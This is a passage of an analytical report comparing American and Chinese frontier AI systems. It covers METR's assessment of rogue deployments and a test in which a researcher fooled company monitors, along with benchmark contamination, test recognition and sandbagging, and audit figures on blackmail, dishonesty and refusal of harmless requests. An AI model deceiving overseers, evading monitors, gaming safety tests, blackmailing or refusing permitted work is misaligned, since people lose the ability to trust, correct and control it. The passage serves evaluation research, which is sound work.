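The fullest assessment of loss of control, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers only American developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them).

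METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. They routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR put little weight on benchmarks of how models tend to behave, which are the source of most of what we know about recent Chinese models.

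METR also tested Anthropic's safeguards by having one of its researchers work inside the company and act in place of an AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors can read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes in the same way. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

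Outsiders have had far less access to Chinese developers. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, but marks those of DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and had no private access. CAICT, a Chinese evaluator that works with an industry alliance, has found high risks in domestic models. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymises most of its results, so readers usually can't tell which model a result belongs to.

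Li points out that open weights allow more outside scrutiny than closed systems do. This scrutiny helps most in assessing means, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and measure what it can do. It helps less with motive, since METR also considered private incident reports and the incentives that training created. It is almost no help with opportunity, which depends on how many agents a company runs internally, what those agents can access and who monitors them.

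METR's access had limits too. Companies could withdraw without anyone knowing and redact their private information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so the report doesn't rank even the American developers against one another.

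## Whether the tests measure both countries' systems equally well

Even an impartial tester has to choose which tasks to set, how to run each model and how to handle its safeguards, and any of these choices can favour one country's models. The choice of tests seems to matter most, since the measured lag can be eight months or almost zero depending on which tests are used.

### Why one American source found 2.7% and another eight months

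The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that the best US model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026 and that the gap had "effectively closed". But on 1 May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models.

The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

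That percentage means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the ranking and the predicted votes would stay the same but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. The 39 points are more informative. By the usual chess formula, the higher-rated model's chance of winning a vote is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

Voters would prefer the American model slightly more than half the time. On CAISI's scale, which uses the same formula, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro.

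The two scales measure different things, though. Arena voters choose the answer they prefer, so two models that both answer everyday questions well will split the votes, even if only one of them could break into a company's network. Arena may therefore make the countries look closer in dangerous capability than they are.

Developers can also tune their models to win votes. Stanford HAI cites research which found that extra training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. In the best-known accusation of this kind, critics said the American company Meta had used specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb the leaderboard. Meta disputed the claims.

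A percentage gap is also hard to interpret without the name of the test. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Stanford's figure was already 2.7% in March, so the two sources can't be measuring the same thing. Anyone who compared Stanford's March figure with Bloomberg's October one would conclude that the gap had barely changed.

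### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, and it inflates the model's score. Public tests are the most exposed because their questions are widely available online, and a developer can include them in the training data by accident.

CAISI's July 2026 results include percentage scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, and PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language.

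| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |

GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public test and 19 behind on the private one. Contamination of GLM-5.2 would produce this pattern, but so would the difficulty of PortBench. Opus 4.8's odds of success were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so the gap didn't widen in terms of odds. The seven-point increase is also barely larger than its standard error of about 6.5 points.

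The comparison with GPT-5.5 gives more reason to suspect contamination. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times on the private one. However, Opus 4.8 also beat GPT-5.5 on the public test and lost to it badly on the private one, so the same reasoning would cast suspicion on Anthropic as well as Z.ai. GPT-5.5 may instead be unusually good at translating programs. A cleaner check would use new, unpublished questions of the same kind as the public ones.

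Other testers have found Chinese models weaker outside the best-known benchmarks. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 rivalled GPT-5.6 and Mythos on coding benchmarks but performed roughly like Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's own biology tests. Moonshot may have trained towards the coding benchmarks, or Kimi K3 may be better at coding than at biology. Clark also noticed "some brittleness" in the model despite its exceptionally strong public scores, though he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

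Saturation, where every leading model gets nearly full marks, also makes the countries look closer. All five models in the table scored at least 95% on each of CAISI's three mathematics tests. On one of them, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95%. That test has only 58 questions, so the difference is one or two answers and doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is better at mathematics.

Some of the lost marks may also come from faulty questions. Stanford HAI reports a review of nine popular benchmarks that found invalid questions at rates from 2% to 42%. The accompanying chart labels these rates "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that proved faulty, so the rate across a full benchmark may be much lower. Faulty questions lower the scores of both countries' models, but they also hide differences between strong models.

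### The criticism of CAISI's tests

Brand and Lambert (2026) make the best-argued criticism of CAISI's V4 Pro result in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter Interconnects. They attribute the large gap to three of the nine tests: PortBench, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the CTF-Archive hacking challenges.

The scores support them. Opus 4.6 led V4 Pro by 14 to 17 points on each of ARC-AGI-2, CTF-Archive and PortBench, while V4 Pro led by an average of less than one point on the other six tests. On those six alone, V4 Pro would appear to match a two-month-old American model, so the choice of tests could account for as much as six months of the eight-month gap CAISI estimated. CAISI also weights its five domains equally, which adds to the effect. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive are each the only one of the nine tests in their domain, so together with PortBench they carry half the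 weight.

The other six tests don't necessarily give a fairer answer, because both models scored at least 90% on four of them, which left little room for either to pull ahead. The three disputed tests were hard enough to separate the models, and the hacking test is the one most relevant to catastrophic risk. Brand and Lambert's point is better taken as a warning about precision. They also cite Epoch AI's index, on which open models have trailed closed ones by roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1.

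A second complaint is that PortBench is private, so nobody outside CAISI can check it for faulty tasks or see whether its format happens to suit American models. A critic could say that American models win most clearly on tests that only the American government can run. This weakness is hard to avoid, because secrecy protects the test from contamination.

The rest of CAISI's record makes deliberate bias less likely. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, and CTF-Archive, one of the three tests that counted against V4 Pro, is public. CAISI also built the 58-question mathematics test on which GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview.

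Private tests could also favor American models. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, but it has to send its questions to outside cloud services to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If a provider kept the questions and trained on them, its next model would have an unfair advantage. There is no evidence that this has happened, but PortBench's questions may be less private from American developers than from Chinese ones.

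### How the testers run the models

Brand and Lambert also object to the simple software that testers wrap around the models. CAISI uses a basic loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Developers train their models to work in richer programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Brand and Lambert say that simple set-ups make models look incapable of porting an application to another programming language, even though Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, has undergone such a port, with a million lines of changes.

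Brand and Lambert are probably right that CAISI's scores understate what Chinese models can do, but this applies to American models too. If Claude gains more from Claude Code than GLM-5.2 gains from its preferred software, testing each model with those tools would widen the gap. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models. The underestimate may indeed be slight for the two models it tested, but better software has made a large difference on other tasks. In 2024, for example, it improved performance in software engineering by almost 40%.

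Prompts can matter just as much. The prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics is only a request for an explanation, an exact answer and the model's confidence in that answer, yet CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without it. Perhaps the marking software failed to find some of the answers. If leaving out the prompt had lowered a score of 97.8% by seven percentage points, GLM-5.2's odds of success would have fallen by a factor of 4.5, which is about 260 points on CAISI's scale. That is more than the 199 points by which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 overall. Mathematics is only one of several domains, so the effect on the overall score would be much smaller, but it could still add weeks or months to the estimated lag. CAISI avoided this error by using the prompt. We don't know whether a better prompt would have helped GLM-5.2, or its American rivals, on the other tests.

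Token limits are another hidden choice. For PortBench and CTF-Archive, CAISI allows each model one million "weighted" tokens. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and all the text it processes, including text it has seen before, counts at a further 2%. Suppose that a model writes 300,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and processes 20 million in total, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step:

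300,000 + (0.23 × 500,000) + (0.02 × 20,000,000) = 815,000

This model finishes within the limit. A model that wrote twice as much but did everything else the same would need 1,115,000 weighted tokens, so it would run out before finishing.

An equal token limit therefore disadvantages wordy models. Kimi K3 may be one of them, because LatchBio found that runs in which a model reasoned at length about how it was being graded used about four times as many output tokens as other runs, and Kimi K3 did this far more often than the other models. The limit seems to matter less for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, since they matched the same American models on UK AISI's short hacking tasks under a much larger limit. An equal dollar budget would favour the Chinese models, which are much cheaper per token.

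The remaining differences in set-up are probably smaller, or could go either way:

| Choice | What the testers did | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights | CAISI stored each of GLM-5.2's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16, as Z.ai apparently does for its own customers | May slightly understate GLM-5.2, though CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's exam scores this way |
| Hosting | CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers | Any mistake would probably understate the Chinese models |
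| Incomplete test | CAISI estimated V4 Pro's CTF-Archive score from some of the tasks | Could go either way |
| Single test | UK AISI and CAISI based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone | Could go either way, with a wider margin of error |

Both scores that CAISI reproduced came from exams with short answers. They are good evidence that nothing was badly wrong, but they don't show whether compression causes small errors that add up over a long task.

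### What filters do to the scores

CAISI switched off the American models' filters in its capability tests. This makes the models look stronger than the versions the public can use, but it is the right choice for measuring what they can do.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent audit, shows that filters can badly distort test scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4% on a biology exam, about what a person would get by guessing, because a filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions. It scored 65.1% on the rest. Kimi K3 scored 88.9%, so a reader who didn't know about the filter would greatly overestimate its lead over Claude.

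The testers didn't remove the refusal training from either country's models, which lowers the score of whichever model refuses more often. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks, and UK AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, so refusals can't have lowered these two models' scores much. If refusals affected the comparison at all, they probably lowered the American models' scores and made the gap look smaller.

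Tests of behaviour are even more sensitive to set-up than tests of capability. Agarwal ran Kimi K3 in two ways, first through Moonshot's service with its filter and step-by-step reasoning on, and then through an outside host with both off:

| Result for Kimi K3 | Moonshot's service | Outside host |
|---|---|---|
| Resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score, out of 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
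| Attempted persuasion in the "undermining control" category | 7% | 95% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

The host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed at once, so Agarwal can't say how much each contributed to the differences in behavior. The audit is also one person's work, though he published his logs. Even so, the differences are so large that a claim about whether Chinese models behave worse than American ones is almost useless unless it states the settings.

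### Chinese models increasingly recognise tests

Until recently, test recognition was mainly a concern about American models. In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, put models through a version of an Anthropic test in which a fictional company threatens the model's goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives the rates of what Neo calls evaluation awareness:

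| Model | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models' rates had been near zero only a few months earlier. Neo Research thinks the rise came from a general increase in ability, and that V4 Pro's rate is low because its reasoning is weaker.

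These rates depend heavily on how researchers count. Agarwal counted V4 Pro as recognising the test in only 1% of cases, while Neo Research's figure was 17%, although both used scenarios derived from Anthropic's. He counted a case only if the model explicitly stated that it was being tested. Kimi K3 did so in most of its blackmail runs. Agarwal read 100 of its reasoning traces himself, and 53 named Anthropic.

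LatchBio found something similar in ordinary scientific tasks. Kimi K3 referred to the evaluation in about 61% of its runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10–14% for the GPT-5.6 models and none for Grok 4.5. It often mentioned a "grader" when the task had none. LatchBio searched for keywords, so it could detect only what the models wrote down. It suspects the other models also notice tests but are less explicit about it.

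*Evaluation Awareness*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, explains that a model that recognises a test may try to appear less dangerous. It would then look better behaved than it is on tests of behaviour, but on tests of dangerous capability it could appear less dangerous only by deliberately scoring lower. If one country's models recognise tests more often, they could therefore seem both safer and less capable than they are.

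This is hard to correct for because, in Agarwal's results, models that recognised a test more often did not consistently behave better. V4 Pro almost never recognised the blackmail test and resorted to blackmail in 98% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised it in 61% of runs and never resorted to blackmail, and it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. But Kimi K3, on the outside host, recognised the test in 91% of runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of them. In another scenario, which gave it a chance to leak information, Kimi K3 recognised the test in only 36% of runs and never misbehaved.

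*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* measures the effect more carefully. The researchers tested eight open-weight models, six of them Chinese, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They inserted statements such as "this is a test" into a model's reasoning or removed them, then compared its answers, which changed only slightly. This suggests that written statements of awareness have little effect on a model's answers, but it doesn't rule out an effect from awareness that the model never writes down, and it may not apply to closed models.

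Little evidence so far suggests that recognising tests raises Chinese models' capability scores. LatchBio found that runs in which a model referred to the evaluation tended to score lower, perhaps because the model focused on guessing the expected answer. In one biology task, Kimi K3 calculated a value of 17.49 for one DNA pattern but reported 17.45, the value for a different pattern that it had chosen as its answer. Such guessing could raise scores on a test with predictable answers. Test recognition is therefore a small and uncertain source of error in capability scores, and it may currently lower the Chinese models' scores. It could cause large errors in tests of behaviour, but nobody can yet say which country's models those errors would favour.

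### Who runs the tests, and what they want

CAISI's political position gives Chinese readers a reason to distrust it. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, the secretary of its parent department said the result showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST. CAISI is also the US AI industry's main government contact on testing.

These interests probably affect what CAISI chooses to measure and emphasise more than they affect the scores. CAISI has published results that are awkward for American companies. Although NIST reported in 2025 that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, by May 2026 CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models would have had good reason to leave out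 the later result.

UK AISI has no national champion at the frontier to protect, but it relies on American developers for early access to their models. The Chinese institutions have less access to American systems, or at least have used it less. Shanghai AI Laboratory left stronger American models out of both its analyses, which made the two countries look closer. It also develops models itself, so it has some interest in how Chinese AI looks. National interest can also affect which estimates get repeated. China Daily, a state newspaper, repeated an American firm's estimate of a 3% gap when several less flattering estimates were available.

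Agreement between testers with different interests is stronger evidence than a reassuring statement from any one of them. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly, which makes it harder for either government's politics to shape the result. But the two governments are allies, the two testers share methods, and they published an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming the models. An outsider would need those names to repeat the comparison.

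Results from testers outside the two governments are a more useful check. On LatchBio's biology tests, Kimi K3 was about level with an American model five months older. The Next Web reports that Neo Research put V4 Pro's hacking ability about three to six months behind Mythos. Since both models appeared in April, Neo's figure must be an estimate of how long DeepSeek will need to catch up. These testers used different tasks, and none found a Chinese lead. Errors are unlikely to have produced a lag in all these results if none existed, but the results can't show whether the lag is four months or eight.

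### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would give both countries' models the same tasks, hard enough that no leading model came close to full marks. Testers could write new questions in the style of a public benchmark and give the models both versions. If a model did much worse than its rivals on the new version, contamination would be the most likely explanation, because both versions would test the same skill.

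Testing effort is harder to match, because giving each model equal tokens, money or engineering time can produce different results. The simplest solution is to publish scores from more than one set-up. A tester could run every model with the same basic software and token limit, then invite each developer to supply its preferred prompt and tools for a second run. The gap between the two countries' systems in the second run would matter more for security, because a serious attacker will also look for the best set-up. Capability tests should keep the providers' filters off, and a separate test should measure what the public can get with the filters on.

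Testers would need to keep the questions secret from developers in both countries. Stanford HAI describes a proposal for something like a supervised exam, run by the research community instead of one agency. It would have secure computers, a steady supply of new questions and delayed publication of results. Testers could also release old questions after replacing them, which would let critics check for faults or national bias without revealing the current questions.

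Each result needs an uncertainty range that reflects the choice of tests as well as chance variation in individual answers. The margin CAISI gave for V4 Pro's score corresponds to only a few weeks, but leaving out three of the nine tests could change the estimated lag by months. A tester can show how much the estimate depends on the choice of tests by recalculating the lag with each test removed in turn.

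Finally, other researchers need to be able to repeat the tests. GLM-5.2's weights are open, so a lab in Beijing or Singapore can run exactly the same model as CAISI. It can't run GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview with the filters off unless OpenAI and Anthropic agree. As long as only the American and British governments have that access, Chinese researchers won't be able to check the results for the American models themselves.

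## Whether the gap is closing, and how unreleased systems affect the answer

A test that overstates the lag can still show whether it is shrinking, as long as the test's methods stay the same. If they make every lag look two months too long, a fall from eight months to six is still a fall of two months. But the published trends differ, mostly because they cover different groups of models and different skills.

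The clearest sign that the gap is narrowing comes from UK AISI. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the best closed models in hacking by 6 to 10 months, and by July 2026 the lag was 4 to 7 months. Because this compares open models with closed ones, it measures the gap between China and the United States only indirectly. Both open models in the 2026 comparison were Chinese, but the institute didn't name the ones from 2025. The open-weight trend would also miss any progress in Alibaba's larger Qwen 4 model, which is available only through the company's own service. And if an American company released the best open model, the open-weight lag could shrink without any Chinese progress.

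In May 2026, CAISI described the US lead as roughly eight months over the period it had charted. In July it estimated about six months, using different tests. It also put both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about four months behind in hacking. Lawfare, citing the joint British and American assessment, described Kimi K3, which came out between those two models, as roughly level with American models from six months earlier. These figures don't show a clear trend within 2026.

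Epoch AI's estimates have barely changed either. Its index shows Chinese models trailing US models by an average of seven months since 2023, and Ahmed reports that Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

The gap narrowed the most in Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, but these measure a difference in benchmark scores. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, they come from LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. One strong Chinese release can close most of such a gap, and only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

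The November figure of up to nine months is a projection. Ahmed started from Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. He argued that the lag could grow to nine months if American companies' defences against copying held Chinese developers back.

| Source | Models compared | What it measures | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed | Lag in hacking | 6–10 months (2025) | 4–7 months (July 2026) |
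| CAISI | Chinese and US | Lag in general capability | About 8 months (May 2026) | About 6 months (July 2026, different tests) |
| CAISI | Chinese and US | Lag in hacking | About 4 months (July 2026) | About 4 months (September 2026) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US | Lag in general capability | 7 months (average since 2023) | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and US | Score gap on LiveBench | 15% (early 2026) | 3% (October 2026) |
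| Ahmed | Mostly open-weight Chinese and Western | Projected lag | 3–6 months (Mozilla, September 2026) | Up to 9 months |

Chinese systems' lag in hacking probably shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. For general capability, the evidence fits a lag that has stayed near half a year. Nobody has yet published a measurement showing that it grew in the autumn.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. CAISI and UK AISI measure it at the Chinese model's release, when it is shortest. After that, the lag grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model appears. GLM-5.3 came out in mid-August, about four months behind in hacking. If no later Chinese model has beaten it, the best Chinese hacking model in late November was level with American models about seven and a half months old, even if neither country had changed its pace. Rankings change for the same reason. The Korea Times' *As world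 debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September.

### How the lag can shrink while the score gap grows

The invented example from the first section described a single moment, when the best Chinese model scored 100 and the best US model 150. Suppose that this was June, and that the figures in January were lower:

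| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model | 70 | 100 |
| Best US model | 90 | 150 |
| Score gap | 20 | 50 |
| Time since US models reached the Chinese score | 6 months | 4 months |

Between January and June, the lag fell from six months to four, but the score gap grew from 20 points to 50. The gap equals the lag multiplied by the average rate of US progress during the lag, and that rate rose from about 3.3 points a month to 12.5.

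Chinese developers' lag, measured in time, shrank between January and June even though US models gained 60 points and Chinese models only 30. The lag depends on how fast each country passed through the same scores. US models took seven months to climb from 70, in July of the previous year, to 100, in February. Chinese models made the same climb in five months, which cut the lag by two months.

A defender who has seen the lag fall from six months to four could therefore be wrong to expect it to keep falling. US models went from 100 to 150 in four months. If Chinese models keep gaining six points a month, they will need more than eight months to do the same, and the lag will have doubled by the time they reach 150.

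CAISI's trend lines can't show this pattern, because a straight line assumes that US models gain the same number of points every month. Under that assumption, the gap in points and the lag in months must grow or shrink together. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes CAISI's May chart as showing a widening gap, and contrasts it with an Artificial Analysis chart on which the gap stays fairly steady. If CAISI's gap did widen, its lag must have grown too, and the single figure of "roughly 8 months" doesn't show that change.

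Hacking may have followed a pattern like the invented example. UK AISI found a shorter lag by matching Chinese models to American ones released before the large jump in April. GLM-5.3 has since made the same jump in building exploits, but its results on long network attacks suggest slower progress there.

### Access to chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Researchers measure the computing used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that GPT-6 Astra used about 10²⁶ FLOP, five times as much.

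This comparison probably overstates the difference in ability. Chinese developers often build mixture-of-experts models, in which only a small part of the model processes any one piece of text. ChinaTalk points out that such models can be stronger than their training computation suggests. Mint quotes the Bloomberg analyst Robert Lea, who attributes much of China's progress to researchers' skill at adapting models to the hardware they can get.

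People who have spoken to Chinese developers give different accounts of how much the shortage hurts. Contributors to Lawfare heard complaints about a lack of computing power from practically every AI researcher they met in China. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing after the July conference in Shanghai in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis", though he says engineers have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. These accounts can both be true, since a company can cope with a shortage and still release its models later than it otherwise would.

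US export policy has moved in both directions. A January 2026 rule allowed sales to China of chips 13 times as powerful as those previously allowed, but capped sales at half the number the maker shipped to US customers. The Council on Foreign Relations called the rule strategically incoherent, arguing that strict enforcement would block most or all exports and loose enforcement would defeat the purpose of the controls. The text of the rule is therefore little help in estimating how many chips Chinese developers received.

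Chinese developers have also rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Ahmed writes that the Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals, and cites a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If that is true, it is the most direct evidence that chips affect the lag, because postponing a release lengthens the lag by the same amount.

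Chinese chips aren't yet a full replacement for Nvidia's. Ahmed lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at two petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) in a low-precision format, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when it runs a finished model. Huawei could make up some of the difference by linking more chips, if China can manufacture enough of them. DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's platform.

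### Distillation and the defences against it

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce those answers from scratch.

American officials say Chinese companies use distillation on a large scale. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee write that developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect model outputs, and they attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation. Several leading Chinese labs deny that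 distillation explains their gains, according to Ahmed.

Both sides could be partly right. Account records can show that someone harvested a model's answers, but not how much those answers improved the model trained on them. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the harvested answers and compare the two. No American agency can run that experiment on Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4, and the Chinese companies have no incentive to publish one.

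Distillation would shorten the lag but make it hard to eliminate. The copying developer can't start until it can use the American model, and it then has to collect answers, train and test. If these steps took three months, a company that relied entirely on distillation would always be at least three months behind, however efficient it became at everything else. It would need another source of improvement to overtake the American developer.

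American developers can slow the process. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and companies increasingly hide a model's full reasoning, which removes some of the most useful training material. DeepSeek is struggling with this, according to a report by The Information that Ahmed cites. It is too soon to see the full effect, since models released in November may have been trained on answers collected before the defences improved.

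GLM-5.3 soon roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, although Anthropic had never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Restricting a model to vetted customers should be an even better defence, because outsiders can't query it, but this result is a reason to doubt that it is enough. Z.ai may have learned from less restricted American models, or from its own training on tasks that a computer can mark automatically.

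### China's new export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export-control catalogue. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a 20 November summary by the law firm Akin, says that exporters already had to register transfers of these technologies, although the ministries had not yet settled what the rules would cover. Final approval could come by the end of the year, according to CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

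A developer would need a licence to export the weights of a leading model. By ChinaTalk's reading, any one of three tests would bring a model under the rule:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a recognised measure, such as performance or use.

No released Chinese model had passed the first test by 20 October, and only four had passed the second, including Kimi K3. The third could cover many more, because a model needs to reach the top ten on only one ranking, and rankings differ. The draft also bans exports of AI with strong offensive hacking ability, which Colville describes as success at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and replicating itself.

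The draft has large exceptions. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and paid connections. Weights that are already public would stay outside the rules, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the government promises automatic licences for some open-source exports. Concordia AI concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight". Colville is less sure, and thinks they could turn out to be extra paperwork or a new way for the state to control which models developers publish.

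The controls could distort the measured lag in either direction. ChinaTalk sees the exemption for public weights as an incentive for developers to rush out large models before the rules take effect, which would temporarily make the lag look shorter. If the government later refused licences for the best models, the open-weight lag would grow even though Chinese developers were as capable as before.

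They could also slow actual development. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times, though a company that owned the servers might qualify for an automatic licence. Developers who rent foreign chips to get around American restrictions would need permission from their own government. CNews suggests some might have to maintain separate versions of a model for China and the rest of the world.

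China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse against critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, but the plan also has commercial and strategic motives. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials were already discussing limits with companies in early July, less than a month after Washington blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models. In September, the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* noted that Beijing might regulate open-weight models in tiers.

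### Why release dates mislead

Every lag in this section uses release dates, because outsiders rarely know when a developer finished a model. If either country's developers hold models back, the lag between releases will differ from the lag between the finished models:

lag in development = lag between releases + US delay − Chinese delay

In a hypothetical case, an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A Chinese company finishes an equally good model in June and releases it in August. The Chinese company was five months behind in development, but the releases are only four months apart because the American company waited a month longer to release its model. If the American company had released its model immediately, the releases would have been seven months apart.

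American developers now hold back their strongest models often enough to affect estimates of the gap. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. It released Fable 5, a model with more safeguards, to the public in June, but the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. OpenAI was discussing GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in early August, weeks before it released the model. A researcher could reasonably date such models by when they were finished, first used by selected customers or sold to the public.

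CAISI's results show how much including a restricted model can affect the measured gap. CAISI compared only publicly released models in May, but included the restricted Mythos Preview in July. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below GPT-5.5, the best public American model in the table, and 36 points below Mythos Preview, so including Mythos Preview nearly doubled the gap. It made no difference on the capture-the-flag test, because GPT-5.5 outscored Mythos Preview.

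Less is known about unreleased Chinese models. The delays developers have announced before releasing weights are short. Z.ai's was two weeks for GLM-5.3. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Alibaba's closed models are harder to assess, and a company could have a stronger system that it uses only internally.

A large hidden Chinese lead is unlikely. A developer with fewer chips than the American leaders would have had to train a better model than theirs and then keep it off the market despite pressure to earn revenue. Lea counts more than 1,100 language models in that market and expects the industry to lose money until perhaps 2030. A hidden advance of a few months is more plausible, particularly in hacking, because several Chinese companies have deliberately weakened that skill in the models they release. Such an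 advance is also plausible at American companies, whose internal models are usually ahead of their products.

Comparisons that include restricted models are also biased toward showing a wider gap. American developers tend to announce such models, publish long documents about them and let the two government institutes test them. If a Chinese developer has a comparable model but doesn't disclose it, the comparison will include only the American model.

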